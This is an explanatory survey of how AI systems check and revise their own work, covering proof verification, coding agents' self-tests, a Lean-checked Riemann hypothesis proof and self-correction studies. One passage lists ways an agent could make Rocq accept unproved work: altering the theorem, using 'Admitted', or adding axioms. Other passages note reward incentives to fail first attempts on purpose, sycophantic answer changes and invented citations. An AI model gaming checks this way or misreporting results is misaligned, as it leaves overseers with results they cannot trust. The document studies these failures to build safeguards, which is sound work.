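Missing knowledge seems to have caused the worst judging errors in a small test reported in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026). Sun collected 21 proofs from work on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had proposed as a test of AI. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. It accepted the other two, which made incorrect mathematics look rigorous in areas where the model's knowledge was weak.

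Sun then had an agent check each proof one step at a time. The agent had to write out each step in more detail and list everything it relied on, instead of judging whether the step looked right. The agent sorted this material into statements from the proof itself, results from elsewhere and routine background. It had to prove every outside result or give a precise citation. To mark a step as flawed, it had to point to a specific error and then reconsider whether the error was real. It accepted a proof only if it had verified every step, and it rejected a proof after confirming a flaw or making no progress five times in a row.

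This agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of those three, the expert author had assumed, by a convention of the field, that a certain group could be represented by matrices. The model didn't recognize the convention and treated the assumption as unjustified. Sun calls such rejections "pedantic hyper-rigor". A system that discards over a quarter of valid proofs will need to generate more of them. This tradeoff is often worthwhile when valid proofs are rare, because each false acceptance is more harmful.

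The result is also uncertain because there were only 10 invalid proofs. A verifier that accepted a quarter of invalid proofs would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all 10. The proofs that fooled the first judge do at least show one way step-by-step checking can help, since the agent had to find support for the unfamiliar claims rather than rely on how they sounded.

Paparas and colleagues tested their panel on a larger set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, all labelled by experts, and report more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for accepting everything. But the panel is given each theorem's published proof to compare with the candidate, which makes the test easier than judging proofs of unsolved problems, where no published proof exists. Paparas and colleagues describe the 100 proofs as held out, but their account of the calibration suggests that an automatic optimiser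 developed the panel's prompt on the same 100. If so, accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

An error rate of this size also affects the panel's benchmark scores. If the panel wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, a model that proved 25% of the theorems would score 30%, close to the 30.3% that Gemini 3.1 Pro received. A model that proved 76% would score about 71%, the top score in the paper, which went to a Google system that combines two models. The ranking would stay the same, but the differences between models would look smaller than they are.

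### Coding agents that check their own work

A coding agent has an advantage over a judge of written proofs because it can run its program and see what happens. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to write a script that waits until a database is ready. The script extracted the database's location from a URL. Before finishing, the agent tried the script on a URL that included a port number, and the error message showed that the script had treated the host and port as the database's name. The agent replaced that part of the script and tested it again.

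The computer ran this test correctly, but the agent had to think of it. If the agent had tested only addresses that its script could handle, every test would have passed. An agent that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into both its program and its tests.

Luo and colleagues measured how often such checks succeed for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Language models read each recording and identified the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official tests, which showed whether this first solution was correct. They compared the result with the outcome of the agent's own checks. These are the averages across the ten agents:

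| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks reveal an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Correct solutions that pass the checks | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Detected errors that the agent repairs | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents almost always checked their work, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed their own checks were correct. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example, with a less accurate verifier. The averages imply that about 30% of the first solutions were correct. The agents passed about 90% of those and about 38% of the wrong ones, so about half of the solutions they accepted were correct.

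When the checks reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. This figure also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. If 90% of first solutions had been correct and the agents had misjudged solutions at the same rates, only a little over 40% of the solutions they flagged would have been wrong. An agent working on easy tasks might then spend much of its time fixing programs that already worked.

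Unreliable checking was still far better than none. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the task, and every agent improved by at least 14.6 points. Some of this gain may reflect work the agents had already planned, since an agent may not have considered its first testable solution finished. Luo and colleagues also had to rely on language models to decide where that first solution ended, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

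### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof checker avoids almost all of these errors, but it checks only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose a company wants a proof that its sorting program works, and an engineer formalises this as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so it could have a valid proof and still be useless. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

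An agent can also exploit the gap between a successful check and a finished proof. Zhou, Li and colleagues list three ways in which Rocq could accept an agent's work even though the agent hadn't proved the theorem it was given:

- The agent could change the theorem into an easier one and prove that.
- It could use a command such as "Admitted", which tells Rocq to move on without a proof and produces no error.
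- It could add an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, from which the theorem follows.

Their system therefore compares the theorem with a copy saved before the agent began, searches the file for commands that skip a proof, and rejects any new axioms. These safeguards protect the statement from the agent but can't detect a statement that was wrong from the start, such as the engineer's.

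The most prominent recent test of formal checking began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. It has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that day that Alpöge had published a four-page note and an archive of computer code. The code ran to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

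He had written it in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean works in two stages, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares to bookkeeping and auditing. A large program translates the code into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller program, called the kernel, checks the result step by step. The kernel is the only part that has to be correct for Lean to reject a wrong proof. The same article reports that eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean".

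The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four a day after the release:

- *Is the statement correct?* Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
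- *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
- *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof, which contained no code that could interfere with them.

The last answer depends on the checkers, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers used here also have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Agreement among these checkers is much stronger evidence than a vote among four calls to one language model, because the checkers have different code and are less likely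 to share a mistake.

The first and third answers deal with the weakness that a proof checker can't remove by itself. They were unusually easy to give here because the hypothesis is famous and its formal definition is a single line that Alpöge didn't write. A proof about a new kind of object needs new definitions, and if the same model writes both the definitions and the proof, people have to read the definitions carefully. Even a familiar theorem requires some attention to how the code fits together. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises authors to make sure that Lean compiles the file containing the main theorem, because a project can otherwise compile without Lean checking that theorem's proof.

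The certificate also covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge's code is meant to prove a generalised version for a broader family of functions as well. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the code that cover both results. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. According to Techno-Science (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT got favourable results from his own checks.

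By December 2026, the proof had passed every reported check, but no human yet fully understood it, as James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, noted. Rubinstein has been writing an account of its ideas with the help of three AI systems, but the 265-page version of 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute* (2026) quotes the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute had not decided whether to make the award.

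## The revising stage: when a second attempt repairs an answer and when it spoils one

Judging an answer doesn't change it. When a verifier reports a fault, the reviser has to rewrite the answer, and it may spoil a correct one, as GPT-3.5 did with Terry's yogurts. Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils correct ones, and how many answers were correct to begin with.

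### The break-even condition

Suppose a system revises every answer. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, s the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and r the chance that it spoils a correct one. Afterwards, the correct answers are those that survived and those that revision fixed, so the new accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s.

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)s is greater than ar, which means that

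s/r > a/(1 − a).

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the right-hand side rises steeply with accuracy. It is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95%, and just over 21 at 95.5%. At 95.5% accuracy, a reviser that spoils 5% of correct answers can't break even, because it would have to fix more than 100% of the wrong ones.

The condition can also be written as a < s/(s + r). A reviser that fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of correct ones helps a generator that is less than 80% accurate and harms one that is more accurate. If those rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards 80% from either side. They probably don't stay the same, since the answers still wrong after one round tend to be harder to fix.

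A verifier can improve the odds by choosing which answers to revise. If u is its false rejection rate and v its false acceptance rate, the new accuracy is

a(1 − ur) + (1 − a)(1 − v)s,

and the ratio s/r only has to exceed a/(1 − a) multiplied by u/(1 − v). With u at 10% and v at 25%, the required ratio at 95.5% accuracy falls from 21 to about 2.8. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the reviser with s = 40% and r = 10%:

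| Accuracy of first answers | Revise everything | Revise what this verifier rejects | Revise only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15.0 | +14.5 | +20.0 |
| 80% | 0 | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| 95.5% | −7.8 | +0.4 | +1.8 |

If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the system loses a chance to repair it. The reviser may also spoil a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects, and these false rejections do more damage when most answers are correct. When only half are correct, using this verifier is slightly worse than revising every answer, because it prevents more repairs than new mistakes.

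The calculation may be too generous because it assumes that s and r are the same for rejected answers as for all answers. If the verifier misjudges a correct answer, the reviser may misjudge it too, especially when the same model does both jobs and the reviser reads a criticism of the answer.

### Huang and colleagues' results from 2023

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction on several models for up to two rounds. They also ran an oracle version, which used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was correct. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions sampled from each test, and the GPT-3.5 figures come from the full sets. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

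| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The values of s and r can't be calculated from these totals, but Reitich works out which values are possible. In the first round on GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it fixed between zero and nine answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. The oracle version had perfect verdicts and could not spoil a correct answer, so its rise to 195 means that it fixed exactly four of the nine wrong answers and failed to fix the other five.

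Oracle feedback also makes guessing more effective. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A model that is told its choice is wrong and then guesses at random among the other four, twice if necessary, would find the right one half the time. Guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed the answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. On CommonSenseQA, they add, the wrong options often seem relevant, so a model that has just been told to look for problems may switch to one.

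The wording of the review prompt made a large difference to accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-2 lost 18.5 points in the first round when asked to report any serious problems, but only 4 when asked to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point with the second wording, or one question in 200. None of the three prompts tested on these two models raised accuracy on either test.

### Self-Refine, and what belonged in the first prompt

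Earlier that year, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had reported large gains from what looks like the same procedure. The model criticises and rewrites its answer up to four times, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. Their instructions call for criticism that is specific (it points to particular words or lines) and actionable (it proposes a change).

Self-Refine tested revision on seven tasks, most of which had no single right answer. Revision raised the share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up from 27.3% to 36.0%. In dialogue, GPT-4's revised reply won 74.6% of comparisons with its first reply. In school mathematics, however, its accuracy only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's review of its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it rarely revised its answers.

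Huang and colleagues object that some of the gains from revision came from a weak first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't make it clear that all of them had to appear. At the review step, the model was asked which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first answers used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

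This explanation is convincing for that task. It may also account for part of the gain on other tasks, such as making code faster, but Huang and colleagues reran only this one.

Revision can also work without any judgement of individual answers, if the same change improves nearly all of them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked Mistral-7B which person had done something when the text didn't say, so the right answer was always "unknown". Telling the model to avoid stereotypes raised its accuracy on questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0%. On such a test, a push towards "unknown" can't spoil a correct answer. In a separate test on toxic language, revision made many of the model's responses less toxic, but the model often failed to pick the less toxic of two of its own responses.

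### Finding the error and fixing it

Mathematics has no such consistent direction for revision, so the reviser needs to know where the mistake is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first mistake in each. In one solution, the model sorts four words alphabetically but leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

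People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. Their method keeps the steps before the mistake, draws a different version of the faulty step and continues from there. Depending on the puzzle, this fixed 18–44% of wrong answers and spoiled 0–11% of correct ones. It could spoil correct answers because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. Restarting from a random step fixed only 5–22% and spoiled 7–16%, so knowing the location helped. But even with the location, most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title overstates the result.

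On the puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, the method repaired 43.9% of wrong answers (s) and spoiled 6.7% of correct ones (r). Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is about 87%. This figure is approximate because r is based on only 45 correct answers, three of which the method spoiled.

In simulations, revision repaired more answers than it spoiled on most of the puzzles once the mistake was located correctly about 60–70% of the time. For each of the five puzzles, a small model was trained to find mistakes in the other four and then tested on the remaining one. It located mistakes more accurately than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below the level needed in the simulations.

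### Answers that change under challenge

A reviser may also change an answer in response to criticism that contains no information. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, so the doubt was of some use. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones, a ratio of about 3. But it started at about 88% accuracy, where the ratio must be 7.6 to break even. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, its accuracy would have fallen by nearly six points. The measured loss was 6.4 points.

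The strength of the challenge mattered more than its content. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by 7.2 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. Laban and colleagues treat this as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to think. Training Mistral-7B on invented conversations of this kind reduced its drop in score by about 60%. In a system with separate stages, the verifier's report takes the place of the doubting user, so a confident false criticism could do similar damage.

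### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use training to change how often a model fixes its wrong answers and how often it spoils its correct ones. When they told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that its solution to a competition problem might contain an error, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled 30% of its correct ones.

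The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections, but the results were poor. One version spoiled more correct answers than the original model had. Adding examples in which a correct answer stays correct made the models cautious. On the test problems, one of these models never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Another version learned to fix the original model's mistakes but not the ones it made after training.

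Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, avoids the last problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But a model can earn the full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating itself, and this is roughly what happened. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages it in two stages:

1. The model earns rewards for correct second attempts, with a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. It can then improve only by learning to revise.
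2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus of α × (second score − first score). If α is 2, fixing an answer earns 2 extra points and spoiling one costs 2.

After SCoRe training, the model's accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 2.3% of its correct ones, so it had mainly learned to leave correct answers alone. A model trained only to answer well reached 61.8% on its first attempt and dropped to 59.4% when it revised. The SCoRe model's second attempt was 2.6 points more accurate than that model's first.

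When α is above 1, the bonus makes a wrong answer followed by a right one earn more in total than two right answers, so a model could earn more by learning to get the first one wrong. There was no sign of this in mathematics, where first attempts improved. On programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two problems in 164 that could easily be chance.

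### Newer models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the basic experiment with 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Huang and colleagues' finding that revision lowers accuracy across the board therefore no longer holds, though it's still close to an even bet. The results follow the formula closely:

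| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has extra training in reasoning, revised about equally well on both tasks. It gained on one but lost slightly on GSM8K because it had started with more correct answers there. It needed a ratio of 12.3 on GSM8K and achieved 10.7. A token limit cut off about half of its first attempts on that task, so a higher limit might change the result.

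The huge gain in the first row is somewhat suspect, because 17.4% is a very low score for a model of this size on school word problems. Qwen-2 7B scored 76.4% in Song and colleagues' tests. As with Self-Refine, part of the improvement may be due to a first prompt that didn't suit the model.

Zhang also compared five revision instructions on BoolQ, using the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch spoiled more additional answers than it fixed. This agrees with the older results on wording and on challenges.

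A classifier can act as a gate, deciding which answers to revise by trying to predict whether revision will help from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With a gate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.0% on BoolQ, compared with 80.8% for its first answers and 72.3% when it revised every answer. But on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using a gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that the gates were chosen without using the test data.

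Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6–1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and suggests that the stronger model's errors lie deeper in its reasoning. If this holds generally, better generators are doubly disadvantaged, because a rises while s falls.

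*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after they first reach a candidate answer. Most of this reflection confirmed the answer, and usually under 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Checking can still help models catch a mistake before they reach any answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models, including some without reasoning training, could recover from errors that researchers had planted in their working.

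*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods could improve accuracy in general, but that reasoning models gained little from adding them and took much longer to answer. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models five turns to improve their answers to 1,000 problems graded with checklists. Most barely improved on their own but improved a lot with feedback. Reasoning models kept returning to points they had already covered, and models in general struggled to work out which checklist items they had missed. Tyen and colleagues' main finding, that locating a fault is harder than fixing it, still seems to hold.

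*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports the most favourable recent results. Revision beat ordinary prompting on tasks such as following explicit constraints and solving word games, and the gains were most consistent where answers were easy to verify. The researchers had picked tasks on which a second pass seemed likely to help, so the results show that suitable tasks exist but give little idea of how common they are.

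### What makes criticism usable

Madaan and colleagues compared specific criticism with generic advice, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and with no feedback. On reversing the sentiment of a review, the scores were 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic advice and 0 with no feedback. On speeding up code, they were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, perhaps because a programmer can apply the usual tricks for faster code without being told which line is slow.

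They also examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. In 33% the criticism misplaced the error, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the reviser carried out good advice badly. Revisers sometimes succeeded despite flawed advice, since the criticism was partly wrong in a third of the successful revisions. The sample is small and the models are old, but the results suggest that improving the critic will usually help more than improving the reviser.

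A useful criticism therefore gives a location and a reason. The reviser can check "Step 4 leaves out *hypochlorite*, which was on the list" before acting on it, but has to take "Step 4 is wrong" on trust. "Are you sure?" doesn't even indicate where to look. Having a reason to check also helps the reviser reject a mistaken criticism and keep a correct answer, which lowers r.

Material from a second model can make a revision better or worse. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading solutions by the weaker Mistral, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In another experiment, on 357 programs that already passed their tests, revision broke 28 programs, or 100 when the prompt also included material from a second model.

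The reviser then has to decide how much to keep. If only the sum in the last line is wrong, the reviser can correct it and keep the rest. If later steps depend on the mistake, the reviser should restart from the faulty step, as Tyen and colleagues' method does. If the whole approach is wrong, the reviser should start again with a new one. For example, one of the programs in the Self-Refine experiments used six nested loops to try every combination of coins, and the useful criticism was to replace the method.

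Restarting partway through a solution saves the sound steps, but it depends on the critic locating the mistake correctly. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. A fresh attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. Keeping the first seven steps and redoing the last three succeeds about 86% of the time if those seven are sound, but it always fails if one of them, such as step 3, contains a mistake. Restarting at step 8 is therefore better than starting again only if the first seven steps are at least 70% likely to be sound. When the critic is unsure where the mistake is, restarting from an earlier step is safer.

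## The three stages run as a loop on mathematical proofs

Research-level proofs are hard for a system that generates, judges and revises, because one bad step can invalidate a proof, there is rarely an answer key, and an expert may need hours to check the argument. Since 2025, several teams have built systems that repeat these three stages on such proofs, mostly written in ordinary mathematical prose. These systems have solved problems that their underlying models failed to solve alone, but they have also returned wrong proofs that their own verifiers had accepted.

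### The loop

The systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly this procedure:

```
candidate = generate(problem)
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    verdict, report = judge(problem, candidate)
    if verdict is CORRECT:  return candidate
    if verdict is FIXABLE:  candidate = revise(problem, candidate, report)
    if verdict is WRONG:    candidate = generate(problem)
return "no solution found"
```

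The verifier chooses among three verdicts instead of two. If a proof's approach is sound but a step is missing, the proof goes to the reviser with the verifier's report. A proof with a hopeless approach is discarded, and the generator starts again.

The verifier checks every revised proof, so the loop returns only proofs that the verifier has accepted. The limit on the number of rounds affects reliability as well as the amount of compute used, because each extra round adds to the risk that an imperfect verifier accepts a wrong proof.

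### Huang and Yang's pipeline for the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems over two days and requires a complete proof for each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for these problems in which one model does every job:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt tells it that a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that it should report partial results it can prove instead of guessing.
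2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks the solution step by step and writes a "bug report".
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts the solution or gives up on it.

Step 2 works around a limit on how much a model can think in one call. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. A second call gives it another 32,768. Huang and Yang saw the drafts improve noticeably at this step, before the verifier had checked them.

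The verifier sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the logic, as when a solution claims that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would make 2 greater than 4.) The verifier then skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks independent parts, such as other cases in a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument. The verifier assumes such a step is true and continues, so one report can cover the whole solution. Its prompt forbids repairs, which keeps judging separate from revising.

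The reviser doesn't have to accept every complaint in the report. If it judges a complaint to be mistaken, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly, as an author might when a referee has misunderstood a paper. A mistaken complaint can then improve the proof instead of damaging it.

The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. Suppose the verifier misses a particular error 20% of the time, independently on each call. A proof with that error would pass all five checks only 0.03% of the time. But if the verifier also wrongly finds a fault in 10% of its checks on a correct proof, that proof would pass all five only 59% of the time. When it failed, it would go back for revision, so the strict rule mostly adds computation. The rule doesn't protect against an error that the model misses every time.

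After long use, Huang and Yang had the impression that the verifier seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags gaps that no mathematician would mind. They didn't measure how often it makes either mistake.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of three models. The comparison figures come from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best for human graders to mark.

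| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

The paper gives five out of six as about 85.7%, but the correct figure is 83.3%. The pipeline's score counts solved problems, while the MathArena figures must include partial marks or averages over several runs, because none of them corresponds to a whole number of problems out of six. The pipeline could also run repeatedly until it got an accepted solution. The gain is too large for these differences to explain easily, but they make its exact size uncertain.

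In the first experiments, Gemini also received hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation.

An outside test gives stronger evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. However, the pipeline used far more computation. Even a solution accepted at once takes at least seven calls to the model: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it.

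All three models failed on the Olympiad's Problem 6, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini's solution assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel, solved the problem in January 2026 with simple prompting and a very large amount of computation. So the loop was not the only way past this obstacle, although the problem had been public for six months by then.

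These results don't show which stage helped. Compared with a single answer, the pipeline adds a stricter prompt, a second thinking allowance, a verifier, a reviser and repeated runs. If most of the gain came from the second allowance, a longer first attempt might have done nearly as well. Removing one part at a time would show which parts helped.

### Aletheia and the value of declining to answer

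Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent whose verifier doesn't see the generator's thinking, runs the same kind of loop. Its generator, verifier and reviser each make several calls to one Gemini base model. They continue until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit.

Feng and colleagues report results on two sets of problems, with human experts marking the answers. One set, IMO-ProofBench Advanced, has 30 problems of Olympiad difficulty. Aletheia scored 93% on the whole set without using any tools. It returned no solution to one problem and scored 96% on the other 29. The 96% is its *conditional accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on only the problems it answered.

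The difference is larger on FutureMath Basic, an internal Google collection of PhD-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of its answers were correct. Suppose it had answered 60 of 100 problems and got 82% of those right. A user would receive about 49 correct proofs and 11 wrong ones. A system that solved the same 49 problems but always submitted an answer would also return 51 wrong proofs. If each proof takes two hours to check, the second system's user would spend 80 more hours checking and find no additional correct proofs.

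Declining to answer is also informative, since a mathematician who gets no answer can try another approach straight away. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable, because experts have little time for checking.

Conditional accuracy counts only the problems a system answers, so a system that answered only the easiest problem in a set could score 100%. The figure therefore means little without the share of problems answered. The verifier may also have rejected correct proofs for some of the unanswered problems.

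Aletheia can search the web, which changed the kind of citation mistakes it makes more than it eliminated them. Without search, the model sometimes invented papers, including one on knots with plausible authors, journal and page numbers. After it was trained to use search, it rarely did this but still misreported the contents of real papers. In one case it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a 1976 paper that doesn't contain it. A verifier that only checks that the paper exists would miss this error.

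### FirstProof, problem by problem

Sun's test proofs came from FirstProof, which offered a cleaner test than most. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* on 5 February and withheld the solutions until 13 February. Daniel Spielman, one of the eleven mathematicians, complained to Scientific American that nearly all papers about using language models come from the companies that make them.

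Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time. No human intervened in writing the proofs. Both runs offered solutions to the same six problems, and mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, assessed them:

| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
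| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No solution | No solution |

The headline result of six correct answers out of six comes from choosing the better proof for each problem, which requires expertise. Run A alone produced four correct proofs out of six, and run B alone produced five, counting the disputed one.

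None of the experts found an error in the proof for Problem 8, but most thought that some steps were vague. They disagreed about whether the proof was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard that the team had chosen for a correct answer.

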